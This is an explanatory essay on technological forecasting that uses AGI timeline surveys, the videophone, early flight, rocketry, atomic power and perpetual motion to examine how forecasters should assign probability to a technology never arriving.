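# Technologies that were long predicted and never arrived, or arrived after being called impossible

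## What it means to say that a technology may never arrive

Technological forecasting is the attempt to predict when an invention will work, go on sale or come into common use. Forecasts have been both too pessimistic and too optimistic. Eminent scientists ruled out powered flight shortly before the first aeroplanes flew. Physicists have expected electricity from fusion reactors since the 1950s, but no reactor yet produces it for sale. Inventors of perpetual motion machines have failed for centuries because such machines would violate the laws of thermodynamics.

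Interest in this record has grown with interest in artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. Definitions of AGI differ in important ways. Researchers, companies and governments want to know when AGI will exist, but forecasters have no earlier cases of it on which to check their methods. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, lists the lack of resolved predictions among the main weaknesses, even though several methods now put their central estimates in the 2030s. Forecasters therefore turn to the history of other technologies, which they hope will help them estimate, among other things, how likely it is that AGI never arrives. The probability a forecaster assigns to an event never happening, as opposed to happening late, is the forecaster's never-mass.

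### Leaving room for "never"

Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 30% chance of existing by 2040, a 70% chance of existing by 2100, and a 10% chance of never existing. The 70% includes the 30%, so the remaining 20% is the chance that AGI arrives after 2100. Someone who hears only "70% by 2100" cannot tell how much of the other 30% is the chance that AGI arrives later and how much is the chance that it never arrives.

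Medical statisticians have a formula for forecasts of this kind. They needed one because some patients relapse after treatment, sooner or later, and others never do. In the notation of *Estimand-based Inference in Presence of Long-Term Survivors* (2024), S(t) is the probability that the event has not happened by time t, η is the share of cases in which it never happens, and Sₐ(t) is the probability of still waiting at time t among the cases in which it does happen eventually. Then

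S(t) = (1 − η) · Sₐ(t) + η

As time passes, Sₐ(t) falls to zero and S(t) levels off at η. In the example, η is 0.1 and S(2040) is 0.7, so Sₐ(2040) is 0.6/0.9, or two thirds. If AGI arrives at all, this forecaster gives it a 33% chance of arriving by 2040 and a 78% chance by 2100.

If 2100 comes without AGI, the forecaster drops the 70% assigned to earlier dates, and "never" makes up 10 of the remaining 30 points. The probability that AGI never arrives has then risen from one in ten to one in three only because time has passed, and nobody has found any new reason to think AGI impossible.

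Few surveys let respondents say that a technology may never arrive. Müller and Bostrom (2016) did so in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. In 2012 and 2013 they asked four groups, mostly AI researchers, for the years by which there would be a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of machines that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Respondents could choose any year up to 5000 or tick a box marked "never". Of the 170 people who replied, 2 ticked the box at the 10% mark, 7 at the 50% mark and 28 at the 90% mark. Ticking "never" at the 90% mark amounts to saying that the probability of arrival will never reach 90%, which leaves more than a 10% chance that such machines never arrive. On that reading, about one respondent in six put the chance of "never" above 10%, and seven put it above 50%.

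Müller and Bostrom left these ticks out of their averages, so the median year they report for a 90% chance, 2075, covers only the people who thought there was such a year. Counting the other 28 as later than any date would have left the median the same or made it later. They also told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so the answers do not account for a war that permanently ended AI research.

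Their paper also reports an unpublished poll from a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College. The organisers asked for the earliest date at which machines would simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence, and 50 of the 123 people who answered (41%) chose "never". The respondents and the form of the question were different, but the wording probably also raised the share who chose "never", because "every other aspect of human intelligence" is a much more demanding standard than "most human professions".

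Other surveys lose the never-mass, the probability that the technology never arrives, when analysts process the answers. In the 2023 round of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, a large survey of AI researchers, respondents typed numbers into text fields, and analysts fitted a gamma distribution, a smooth curve with two adjustable parameters, to each person's answers. The cumulative probability of a gamma distribution always approaches 100%, so the fitted never-mass is zero whatever the respondent believed. A few respondents may have wanted to give "never" some probability. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reports the raw answers to the question of when there would be a 90% chance that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The median answer was 100 years, and the mean was about a million years. A mean that high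 requires at least a few gigantic entries, which may be the closest respondents could get to "never" in a number field.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most members of the institute's panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The published figures do not show how much of the other 20% reflects later agreement and how much reflects none at all.

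### When has a technology arrived?

These percentages mean little without an arrival criterion, the test a technology must pass to count as having arrived. Three common criteria are that the technology has been demonstrated, that it is on sale, and that it is in wide use. A technology can meet these criteria many years apart. Bayus, Kang and Agarwal (2007) describe an incubation period between a product's invention and its launch, followed by a period of low sales before the market grows. The zipper became a commercial success 44 years after it was patented.

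The videophone took longer. Bell Telephone Laboratories, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T, gave the first public demonstration of two-way video telephony on April 9, 1930, when it connected two buildings in New York for the press. *The Picturephone System* (1971), a foreword in the company's own journal, gives that date and also records a one-way demonstration in 1927. AT&T began selling the service on June 24, 1964, when it opened public Picturephone booths in New York, Washington and Chicago, as Radio-Electronics (1964) reported that September. A three-minute call cost $16 to $27.

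Even the date a technology was first sold can be disputed. Young (2020), in *Fifty Years Into "Picturephones," CMU Revamps Original Machine With Modern Twist*, dates the first commercial Picturephone network to June 30, 1970, when the mayor of Pittsburgh used a desk set to call the chairman of Alcoa. AT&T expected 100,000 subscribers by 1975 and a million by 1980. A year after the launch, Pittsburgh had 33 sets, and in 1973 the company stopped trying to market the service nationally.

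Wide use came decades later. The Pew Research Center's *Video Calling and Video Chat* (2010) found that 19% of American adults had tried a video call by the summer of 2010. Pew's *How the internet and technology shaped Americans’ personal experiences amid COVID-19* found that 81% had made one between the start of the pandemic and April 2021. If the videophone arrived when half of American adults had made a video call, it arrived between those two surveys, at least eighty years after the demonstration.

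Someone who said in 1930 that the videophone was forty years off would have been right about when it would go on sale but wrong by at least forty years about when it would be widely used. If the criterion had specified the device AT&T was offering, a separate telephone set with its own screen, the verdict would be different again, because smartphones and laptops took over its function and the separate device disappeared as a product.

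The same problem affects AGI. In the 2023 survey, AI researchers answered two nearly equivalent questions. One asked when machines would be able to accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the other asked the same about every occupation. The median answers were 2047 and 2116. Adamczewski points out that the two should agree, since occupations consist of tasks. The 69-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled date in mind. Both definitions included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption", so the questions were about what somebody could build.

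The Forecasting Research Institute counts a system as AGI only if it is commercially available. The system must also outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, and cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. Machines could pass a test that doesn't require commercial availability years before any company put one on sale, and they would never meet the Institute's definition if law or caution kept them off the market for good.

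### Five outcomes

With a criterion and a forecast date in hand, a scorer can put each past forecast into one of five classes.

| Outcome | Position on the date of scoring |
|---|---|
| Arrived on time | The technology met the criterion by the forecast date |
| Arrived late | It met the criterion after the forecast date |
| Still waiting | It has not met the criterion, and may be late or may never come |
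| Abandoned | It worked, and its backers then gave it up for reasons of cost, law, safety or demand |
| Forbidden | Well-established physical law or a mathematical theorem rules it out |

A technology is "on time" or "late" only relative to a particular forecast. Video calls arrived decades later than AT&T projected, but several centuries earlier than in magazine publisher Hugo Gernsback's 1911 novel, which is set in 2660. A scorer has to set aside forecasts whose date has not yet come, because they belong in none of the classes.

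Technologies that have not yet arrived include both ideas that nobody now works on and deferred technologies, which are possible in principle and which people still pursue, but which keep missing their forecast dates. Fusion power is the standard example of a deferred technology.

Abandoned technologies are harder to classify, because they did work. The supersonic airliner arrived if the criterion is that it was sold, but not if a passenger must be able to book a seat on one today. Abandonment can also be temporary. Anybody scoring the Picturephone in 1974 would have correctly marked it as abandoned. Frederic D. Schwarz's *Sometimes A Dumb Notion*, an undated Invention & Technology article written after 2000, calls it in its subtitle the technology of the future that "always has been, always will be". Schwarz had good evidence. AT&T had failed again with a colour model in 1992, a wireless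 version had flopped in 2000, and he thought that most people did not want to be seen while they talked. That may have been true of the people he had in mind, but internet connections, cheap cameras and then a pandemic changed what a video call cost and what it was for.

A scorer can therefore write "never" with real confidence only for technologies in the forbidden class, and even then a theorem applies only to the machine it describes.

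### Why the share still waiting is only a ceiling

Suppose a panel in 1966 predicted 100 inventions, all for dates before 2000. Today, 60 have arrived, 2 have been shown to be impossible, and 38 are still waiting. (This example leaves out abandoned cases for simplicity.) So 40% of the inventions have not arrived so far, but the share that never will could be anywhere from 2% to 40%, because the remaining 38 may all be impossible or may all arrive by 2100. If eight more arrive by 2046, the maximum drops to 32%. For a fixed list and a fixed criterion, the maximum can fall over time but never rise, and the minimum rises only when somebody shows that one of the remaining inventions cannot exist.

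Statisticians call an observation of this kind right-censored, meaning that the study stopped before the event happened, and nobody knows when, or whether, it would have. Medical researchers who estimate the share of cured patients have had to define when they may treat "has not relapsed" as "will not relapse". *A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness* (2026) sets out their condition, sufficient follow-up, which requires the study to run past the time by which every patient who is going to relapse would have done so. If the study stops sooner, the patients still well at the end include both those who are cured and those who will relapse later, and the data cannot separate them, as *A parametric framework for assessing and estimating sufficient follow-up time* (2026) also stresses.

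Nobody knows how long a predicted technology can take to arrive. The videophone suggests that coming into wide use can take more than eighty years, which is longer than anyone has been able to follow the forecast lists of the 1960s. If arrival means wide use, those lists probably haven't been followed for long enough, so their unfulfilled items give only an upper limit on how many of the technologies will never arrive.

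Censoring also limits what anyone can learn by scoring the forecasters themselves. Jonkers and Van Wallendael (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data*, propose judging a forecast of timing only on what an observer could have seen by the cut-off. Consider the forecaster who gave 30% by 2040, 70% by 2100, 20% later and 10% never, and a rival who gave the same probabilities for every year up to 2100 but put the remaining 30% on never. In 2100 the two would get identical scores, whatever had happened. A track record can therefore show that a forecaster is good at predicting dates without showing anything about the probability that forecaster gave to "never". According to the 2026 review of AGI forecasting, experts will go on disagreeing until AGI "either arrives or demonstrably fails to materialize", but it is hard to picture how failure could be demonstrated, because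 a missed date shows only that AGI did not arrive by then.

### Reference classes and base rates

If 30 of the last 100 new restaurants in a town closed within a year, the base rate of closure is 30%. Those 100 restaurants are the reference class, meaning the past cases that someone treats as comparable. A banker who knew nothing else about the next restaurant would sensibly start from 30%, then adjust after learning about the cook and the rent.

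People rarely argue about which restaurants belong in the set, but most of the argument about AGI is over which technologies to compare it with. The online essay *some examples of technology timelines* lists perpetual motion machines, which proved impossible, and flying cars, which it classes as possible in principle but never in practice. It also lists contact lenses, weather forecasts and software that reads printed text, all of which kept improving until people noticed that they had become very good. Choosing which of these to compare AGI with can settle the answer before any counting begins. Grouping AGI with perpetual motion machines gives a base rate of 100% for never arriving, while grouping it with contact lenses gives 0%, because everything in that group arrived.

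A less arbitrary procedure is to start with technologies that people seriously forecast, including those now forgotten, and count their outcomes under a stated criterion. We can then ask how many had still not arrived long after their predicted dates, how many of those we have reason to classify as "never" and not merely "late", and how much probability a forecaster can justify assigning to AGI never arriving, based on the results.

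## Powered flight and other inventions that experts called impossible

People who distrust confident claims that something will never happen usually cite the aeroplane. Wilbur and Orville Wright, who ran a bicycle business in Dayton, Ohio, first flew one in December 1903. The scientists who had doubted it was possible wrote more carefully than the one-line quotations now repeated suggest, and their articles show fairly exactly where their reasoning went wrong.

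### Simon Newcomb's argument

Simon Newcomb, one of the best-known American astronomers of his day, made the fullest case against flight. In *Is the Airship Coming?*, which McClure's Magazine printed in September 1901, he argued that unless somebody learned to control gravity, a machine could stay up only by floating, like a balloon, or by moving wings through the air. He thought balloons would be too bulky to carry passengers and freight under ordinary conditions.

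He compared two winged machines of identical design, one twice as long, wide and thick as the other. The larger has eight times the volume, and so eight times the weight, but only four times the wing surface. Each square foot of its wing must therefore hold up twice as much. He added that a bigger engine would not make up the difference, because its power would grow more than fourfold but less than eightfold.

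Newcomb therefore concluded that small machines would have the advantage, and he found the same pattern in animals. Most fliers are tiny insects, and his largest example, the condor, weighs much less than a man. He expected the first successful flying machine to be the work of a watchmaker and to carry nothing heavier than an insect. He thought a machine that carried a man would need a new metal or a new force. A sheet of that metal 20 metres square and a millimetre thick would have to be as stiff as a board and weigh no more than a ton.

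Newcomb declined to say that flight was impossible, because he knew that other learned men had embarrassed themselves that way. He argued instead from the record of invention. Mathematicians had tried for thousands of years to square the circle, trisect an angle and double a cube, and had finally proved that none of the three could be done. Flight was also "a wonder long sought and never found", and he thought past successes in other fields gave little reason to expect this one. The geometrical problems were a poor reference class, because no theorem ruled out flight as theorems had ruled them out. Earlier attempts to fly had failed for the simpler reason that nobody had yet combined a good enough wing with a light enough engine.

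The obvious reply to Newcomb was that birds fly. A bird is an existence proof, a natural or working example showing that a thing can be done, as the brain is for intelligence. Newcomb answered this reply in a second article, published in October 1903 in the Independent, a New York weekly, and reprinted it with parts of the first in *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields* (1906). "The example of the bird does not prove that man can fly", he wrote, because a bird steers itself, while a machine must also lift a pilot who is 150 pounds of dead weight. This is a fair point about birds, but a better example already existed. In May 1896 Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution in Washington, had flown an unmanned steam-driven model of about 25 pounds for more than half a mile. Newcomb described his insect-carrying machine five years later, when it was already out of date.

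Newcomb's 1906 book also contains his most confident sentence. He wrote that no combination of known materials, machinery and forces would carry men "long distances through the air", and he thought this was as well demonstrated as any physical fact could be. By then the Wrights had been flying for more than two years. In one place the reprint is gloomier than the original. In the Independent, as quoted by Today in Science History, Newcomb thought it "quite likely" that the twentieth century would see forces that let people fly between continents faster than a bird. In the book he changed this to "not impossible".

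### Langley, the *New York Times* and the Wrights

Langley's models had won him $50,000 from the US Army for a full-sized machine, which he called the Aerodrome. On 7 October 1903 his assistant Charles Manly tried to fly it from a launching ramp over the Potomac River. The machine went straight into the water, and two days later the *New York Times* mocked the attempt in an editorial, *Flying Machines Which Do Not Fly*.

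The editorial is famous for its estimate that a working flying machine would take from one million to ten million years. The number came from a joke about evolution. The writer supposed that a bird with rudimentary wings needs a thousand years to learn to fly well, and a bird with no wings needs ten thousand. He allowed a machine a thousand times as long because birds improve by trying to fly, whereas a machine only obeys natural laws. The estimate also depended on materials with a better ratio of strength to weight. Read literally, it puts flight very far in the future but does not call it impossible.

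The Wrights began to assemble their powered machine at Kitty Hawk, on the coast of North Carolina, on the day the editorial appeared, according to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *Wilbur and Orville Wright*. Broken propeller shafts delayed them for weeks. Langley tried again on 8 December. The Aerodrome "darted upward, described a circle, and plunged into the river", according to a report from that month, *Accidents to the Lebaudy and Langley Flying Machines*. Futility Closet's *Pie in the Sky* (2011) quotes a *Times* editorial of 10 December that advised Langley to stop wasting his time and money.

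The Wrights made a first attempt on 14 December, from the slope of a sand hill. The machine stalled after three and a half seconds and came down 105 feet away. According to the Library of Congress, the brothers did not count this as a true flight. On 17 December they started from level ground into a wind of more than 20 miles an hour and flew four times.

| Flight | Pilot | Time | Distance over the ground |
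|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Orville | 12 seconds | 120 feet |
| 2 | Wilbur | about 12 seconds | about 175 feet |
| 3 | Orville | 15 seconds | a little over 200 feet |
| 4 | Wilbur | 59 seconds | 852 feet |

Retellings have added errors. *The New York Times Said Machines Wouldn't Fly For A Million Years* (Funnell, 2025) gives the greatest height as 852 feet, but the machine stayed within about 14 feet of the sand.

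The Wrights' achievement was that their machine took off under its own power, held its height and responded to the controls. In the statement they gave to the Associated Press in January 1904, reproduced in Smithsonian Education's *First Flight*, they stressed that gravity had not helped them take off. Distance alone would have been a bad test of whether powered flight had arrived. By the *Times*'s own account, Langley's machine travelled about a hundred yards on 7 October before it hit the river, further than any of the Wrights' first three flights.

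### Where the argument from size fails

Newcomb was right that weight grows with the cube of size and wing area with the square. His conclusion fails because lift depends on more than area. The Wrights designed their wings with a formula that engineers already used, which the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *The Wright Story* sets out:

L = k × S × V² × C

L is the lift in pounds, S the wing area in square feet, V the speed through the air in miles an hour, and C a number that depends on the shape of the wing and its angle to the air. The constant k is the pressure coefficient of air, about 0.0033 in these units. Lift rises with the square of the speed, so doubling a wing's speed lets it hold up four times the weight.

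The Wrights' machine, the Flyer, had 510 square feet of wing in two layers and weighed 605 pounds empty, according to *1903 Wright Flyer Specifications*, which puts the average weight of the pilots at 145 pounds. The total was therefore 750 pounds. The brothers gave its speed through the air as 30 to 35 miles an hour. At 34 miles an hour the formula gives

L = 0.0033 × 510 × 34² × C ≈ 1,946 × C

To lift 750 pounds, the wings needed a lift coefficient (C) of about 0.39, an ordinary value for a gently curved wing tilted a few degrees. At half the speed and the same angle, they would have lifted only about 190 pounds.

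If we doubled every dimension, as Newcomb did, the Flyer would weigh 6,000 pounds and have 2,040 square feet of wing, so each square foot would carry twice the load. It could still fly, but it would have to go √2 times as fast, at about 48 miles an hour instead of 34.

Flying faster takes more power, and Newcomb was right to see a difficulty here. Twelve horsepower, the figure usually given for the Flyer's engine, can supply at most 132 pounds of thrust at 34 miles an hour, before losses in the chains and propellers. The wings therefore had to produce at least 5.7 pounds of lift for each pound of air resistance. If the Flyer were doubled in size and that ratio stayed the same, resistance would rise eightfold and speed by a factor of 1.41, so it would need about 11 times the power, or 136 horsepower. Newcomb expected an engine of twice the size to give less than eight times the power, and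 on that assumption the doubled Flyer would not get off the ground. The law of the cube therefore does limit aircraft, through the engine, but engines that produce more power per pound raise the limit. The Wrights had a petrol engine that gave 15.6 horsepower in a test in June 1903, while Newcomb considered only steam and electricity in his 1903 article.

In the 1906 chapter, Newcomb explained that a flat surface moving fast enough can bear any weight. Experiments by the inventor Hiram Maxim had persuaded him of this. But a few pages later he compared the two machines by weight and area alone, as though they flew at the same speed. He also imagined the pilot moving at "several hundred feet per second" and asked how the pilot would ever stop. The Flyer moved at about 50 feet per second through the air and, against the wind, about 15 over the ground. Newcomb mentioned that the pilot could tilt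 the wing further as he slowed down, which is how aeroplanes land, but rejected the idea because it would increase resistance.

He also believed that any engine failure would be fatal because the machine would drop. In 1903 the Wrights made more than 200 flights without an engine, in the glider they had built the year before.

The larger machine also did not have to copy the smaller one. Alexander Graham Bell, the inventor of the telephone, had pointed out that a designer could add lifting surface by multiplying small units. Newcomb accepted this, saying that his law applied only to machines of the same model. The Flyer's two stacked wings used much the same idea, and wood, cloth and wire bracing supplied the stiffness that Newcomb had wanted from a miraculous metal sheet. Even so, the Wrights worried constantly about size. According to the National Park Service's *The Wright Flyer*, the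 engine forced them to enlarge the wings, which then added more weight.

People who believed flight was possible also relied on bad data. The accepted value of k, the air-pressure coefficient used to calculate lift, was 0.005, about 50% too high. According to NASA, the Wrights' 1901 glider produced only a third of the lift they had calculated. Wilbur admitted in a 1908 speech in Paris that he had told Orville in 1901 that men would not fly for fifty years. The brothers built a wind tunnel and measured the coefficients themselves.

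### What Lord Kelvin wrote

The most widely quoted sceptic is the physicist Lord Kelvin, who supposedly declared in 1895 that heavier-than-air flying machines were impossible. MacTutor, a history of mathematics site at the University of St Andrews, includes the line with the note "Speaking in 1895". But Today in Science History's *Baron William Thomson Kelvin Quotes* marks it as a misquotation with no known authentic source. Unless someone finds a speech or article that contains it, the quotation should not be used as evidence.

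In a letter of 8 December 1896, Kelvin declined to join the Aeronautical Society. Baden Baden-Powell, an army officer who flew in kites, was rebuilding the society, whose membership had sunk to three according to The Engines of Our Ingenuity. Kelvin wrote that he had "not the smallest molecule of faith in aerial navigation other than ballooning" and expected no good results from the trials he heard about. The letter gives no reasons, and saying he had no faith in it is a weaker claim than calling it impossible.

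He went further in a newspaper interview in April 1902, when he said that no balloon and no aeroplane would ever be practically successful. The word "practically" makes this prediction hard to judge. The Wrights flew 600 days later, but aeroplanes took much longer to become practical in the sense of carrying passengers and mail for money.

### Rockets, atoms and missiles

On 13 January 1920 the *New York Times* published an editorial ridiculing a paper by Robert Goddard, a physicist at Clark College in Massachusetts who had proposed that a rocket could reach the Moon. The newspaper accused him of ignoring "the need to have something better than a vacuum against which to react". But a rocket pushes against the gas that it throws out behind it, and surrounding air only gets in the way. Goddard had already fired small rockets in a vacuum chamber and measured their thrust, and his paper described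 the tests. The *Times* printed a correction on 17 July 1969, the day after Apollo 11 set off for the Moon.

On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told the British Association for the Advancement of Science that splitting atoms was "a very poor and inefficient way of producing energy", in the words of the next day's *Times* of London. Anyone who looked to it for power, he said, was "talking moonshine". He was right about the method he was discussing. His colleagues split atoms by firing protons at them, and although each hit released far more energy than the proton had carried, nearly all the protons missed. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard read the report and thought of a different method, in which a nucleus struck by one neutron would release two and the reaction would sustain itself. Nobody knew of a nucleus that would do this until chemists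 in Berlin discovered the fission of uranium in December 1938. Enrico Fermi's group in Chicago ran the first reactor on 2 December 1942, nine years after Rutherford's speech.

Vannevar Bush, the engineer who had directed American military research during the Second World War, told a Senate committee in December 1945 that he was confident a rocket able to carry an atomic bomb 3,000 miles and hit a city was a very long time away. "I don't think anyone in the world knows how to do such a thing", he said. The German V-2, the best rocket of the war, had a range of about 200 miles and often missed its target by several miles, and an atomic bomb weighed more than four tons. On 21 August 1957, the Soviet Union flew its R-7 rocket about 3,700 miles. By then engineers had learned to fire clusters of large engines together, and the invention of the hydrogen bomb had made a miss of a few miles matter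 much less.

### Sorting the errors

Some of these forecasters used a wrong physical model, and others used a sound model with inputs that were incomplete or soon out of date. Others were judging how useful a technology would be, but their wording makes it sound as if they were judging whether it was possible.

| Claim | Date | Main error | Refutation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb on carrying a man | 1901–1906 | Wrong model: speed left out of the scaling; also old engine data | 17 December 1903 |
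| *New York Times* on flying machines | October 1903 | Wrong model: an analogy with evolution | 17 December 1903 |
| *New York Times* on rockets | January 1920 | Wrong model: thrust needs air | Goddard's earlier vacuum tests |
| Rutherford on atomic power | September 1933 | Right model, with a process still unknown | 2 December 1942 |
| Bush on long-range missiles | December 1945 | Right model, outdated inputs | 21 August 1957 |
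| Maxim on air travel | August 1906 | Judgement of usefulness | Gradual, complete by the 1950s |

Hiram Maxim belongs in the last row because he had built a large steam-powered flying machine and did not doubt that flight was possible. Gizmodo's *Aerial Navigation Will Never Be Popular (1906)* reproduces an article in which he doubted that flying machines would ever carry ordinary traffic. Newcomb made a similar judgement when he wrote that a Bostonian with wings would hardly reach New York faster or more cheaply than by train. He kept this separate from his physics, but a reader who skims his article can easily confuse the two. By the late 1950s more people crossed the Atlantic by air than by sea.

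Newcomb's claim about "long distances" lasted longer than his claim about carrying a man. Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* compared the long-distance claim with Harry Atwood's August 1911 journey, which he completed in stages over several days. The Dominion's *The Limits of Flight* (1908) reported that Newcomb still did not share the public's belief in great practical progress.

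The British science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke proposed a simpler division in *Profiles of the Future* (1962). He described a failure of nerve, in which the forecaster has all the relevant facts but cannot accept the conclusion they lead to, and a failure of imagination, in which the forecaster reasons correctly from the known facts but does not allow for a vital fact that is still undiscovered. Clarke put Newcomb and Bush in the first group and Rutherford in the second.

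The difference matters to anyone estimating the probability that a technology will never arrive. A reader in 1903 could have used the lift formula to catch Newcomb's mistake. No calculation available in 1933 would have corrected Rutherford, who could at most have reserved some probability for undiscovered processes. Clarke's categories do not help a forecaster decide how much to reserve, because the forecaster cannot tell beforehand whether a vital fact is missing.

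Clarke also stated, in what became known as his first law, that a distinguished but elderly scientist is "almost certainly right" when he says that something is possible and "very probably wrong" when he says that it is impossible. Clarke drew the second half from famous mistakes, which people remember far better than the times a scientist correctly told an inventor that his machine would not work. Without a count of both, there is no figure to support "very probably".

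## Perpetual motion and other machines that physical law forbids

Scientists who called perpetual motion impossible were right. A perpetual motion machine would do useful work forever without fuel or another power source. Some designs would create energy, which the law of conservation of energy (the first law of thermodynamics) forbids. Others would conserve energy but turn the heat of their surroundings entirely into work, which the second law forbids.

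### A wheel that creates energy

Inventors returned most often to the overbalanced wheel. Jenkins (2013), in *The mechanical career of Councillor Orffyreus, confidence man*, traces it to the Indian astronomer Bhāskara II in the 12th century. In the version that the Marquess of Worcester designed in about 1640, the weights on the right always hang further from the centre than those on the left. A weight further out turns the wheel with more force, so Worcester expected the right side to keep sinking.

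He had overlooked the number of weights. As Chest of Books' *Perpetual Motion* explains, there are more of them on the rising side, which makes up for their shorter reach. Energy offers a simpler way to reach the same result. A one-kilogram weight that descends one metre releases 9.8 joules, whatever path it takes, and lifting it back takes 9.8 joules. After a full turn every weight is back at its starting height, so gravity has supplied no energy, and friction has slowed the wheel. John Desaguliers, who conducted experiments for the Royal Society in London, published essentially this argument in 1721.

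It was less obvious then than it looks now, because physicists still disagreed about what a moving body conserves. Willem 's Gravesande, a professor at Leiden, thought it was mass times speed (mv). The speed of a falling body grows with the square root of the height, so a fall of four feet produces only twice the speed of a fall of one foot. He imagined a weight that falls one foot four times, hands over its motion at each step, and then uses the total to climb back up four feet. If a one-foot fall yields one unit, the account looks like this:

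| Conserved quantity | Gained in four one-foot falls | Needed to climb four feet | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| mv | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| mv² | 4 | 4 | 0 |

If the force of a moving body were proportional to its speed, a machine could gain enough force in each cycle to run forever. 's Gravesande tested this by dropping weights into soft clay and wax. The dents grew in proportion to the height of the fall, and he concluded that force is proportional to the square of the speed. He withdrew his argument for perpetual motion in 1722.

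's Gravesande continued to believe in one wheel, built by Johann Bessler, who called himself Orffyreus. Bessler had exhibited wheels in German towns since 1712 with the workings covered. In 1717–18 the ruler of Hesse-Kassel sealed one in a room for several weeks and found it turning rapidly when he reopened the door. 's Gravesande wrote to Isaac Newton that no outside power was moving it. In 1727 Bessler's maid ran away and revealed that members of the household, including her, had always turned the wheels from an adjacent room. The public test had fooled 's Gravesande, a competent physicist, while Desaguliers had reached the right answer without inspecting the wheel.

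### An engine that runs on the warmth of the sea

In the early 1880s John Gamgee, a British inventor, offered the US Navy a ship's engine that needed no coal. Ammonia boils far below the freezing point of water, so seawater is warm enough to boil it. The vapour would push a piston, cool as it expanded, turn back into liquid and start again. The sea would supply all the energy as heat, so the design did not violate conservation of energy.

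The scheme fails when the vapour has to turn back into liquid, because expansion condenses only a little of it. The rest must give up its heat to something colder, and nothing on board is cold enough. A refrigerator could condense it, but running the refrigerator would take at least as much work as the engine produced.

When heat leaves a body, the body loses entropy equal to the heat divided by the body's absolute temperature. Under the second law of thermodynamics, the total entropy of everything involved cannot fall. Suppose an engine takes 1,000 joules of heat from surface seawater at 290 kelvin (17 °C) and turns all of it into work. The sea loses 1,000/290, or about 3.4, joules per kelvin of entropy and nothing else gains any, so the engine is impossible. If the engine can also reach deep water at 278 kelvin (5 °C), it must deliver at least 959 joules of heat there to balance the entropy,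 which leaves at most 41 joules of work.

Physicists have never found a machine that violates the first law of thermodynamics. The second law is statistical, so the entropy of a microscopic system can briefly fall by chance, but nobody has found a way to get useful work from these decreases. Both laws apply to every possible design.

### How institutions closed the question

On 3 May 1775 the Royal Academy of Sciences in Paris voted to stop examining papers on squaring the circle, which means constructing a square with exactly the same area as a given circle using only ruler and compass. The minute mentions only that problem, but Jacob (2005), in *Interdire la quadrature du cercle à l'Académie*, writes that the ban extended to trisecting the angle and to perpetual motion. The Academy had received more than 300 papers on squaring the circle since 1686. In the last, a duke's valet made π equal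 to 256/81 by defining the square root of a number as one eighth of it.

The Academy gave four reasons. James Gregory and Newton had proved a related construction impossible, more than seventy years of experience had shown that refuting would-be solvers did not discourage them, a false rumour held that governments were offering a large prize, and the obsession had ruined families. These reasons did not prove that the problems themselves were insoluble. Pierre Wantzel proved in 1837 that compass and straightedge cannot trisect every angle, and Ferdinand Lindemann proved in 1882 that they cannot square the circle. In the 1840s, physicists established the general conservation of energy, which rules out machines that produce energy from nothing.

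The Academy was therefore relying largely on a long record of failure, as Newcomb did when he argued against flight, though it was right about all three problems and Newcomb was wrong. It also did not need certainty for its practical aim, because papers that were very unlikely to be correct were not worth reading.

American patent examiners still read applications for perpetual motion machines, but they make the inventor prove the claim. According to *608.03 Models, Exhibits, Specimens*, part of the United States Patent and Trademark Office's manual, examiners do not ordinarily require a model to show that a device works, "with the exception of cases involving perpetual motion". They can also reject an invention that contradicts accepted science, on the ground that a device that does not work is not useful. *Chapter §10.06 Inoperability* gives the example of Newman v. Quigg, a case about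 an "Energy Generation System Having Higher Energy Output Than Input". Government engineers tested Joseph Newman's device and measured less power coming out than going in, and a federal court upheld the refusal of his patent in 1989.

### Faster-than-light signals and antigravity

Einstein's special theory of relativity rules out faster-than-light signals, provided that no effect can come before its cause. Suppose one observer sees a signal cover a distance x in a time t. A second observer, moving in the same direction at speed v, measures the time as

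t′ = γ(t − vx/c²)

where c is the speed of light and γ is a positive number. A signal travelling at 2c covers x = 2ct, so t′ = γt(1 − 2v/c). This is negative if v is more than half the speed of light, which means that the second observer sees the signal arrive before anyone sends it. Two people moving apart fast enough, each with such a transmitter, could arrange for a reply to arrive before the question. Quantum mechanics offers no way round this. Measurements on two entangled particles agree with each other over any distance, but nothing an experimenter does to one particle changes the statistics of the other, so the pair cannot carry a message.

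The prohibition on faster-than-light travel is very firm, though less so than conservation of energy. General relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, has solutions in which space carries a ship faster than light, but they need large amounts of negative energy, which nobody knows how to produce.

Newcomb had mentioned control of gravity as one route to flight, and it also appears on forecast lists from the 1960s. A plate that blocked gravity without using power would violate conservation of energy. Weights on a wheel could rise over the plate without effort and fall with full force on the other side, making the wheel a perpetual motion machine. A device that consumed as much energy as the lifting requires would not violate that law. The obstacle to such a device is that all known matter attracts other matter, and in 2023 physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva,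 found that even antimatter falls downwards.

### Lead into gold

Alchemists also failed for centuries to make gold from lead, for a reason that sounds equally final. A lead atom has 82 protons in its nucleus and a gold atom has 79, and chemical reactions rearrange electrons without changing the number of protons. A chemist in 1850 would have been right to say that no mixture of reagents would ever turn lead into gold.

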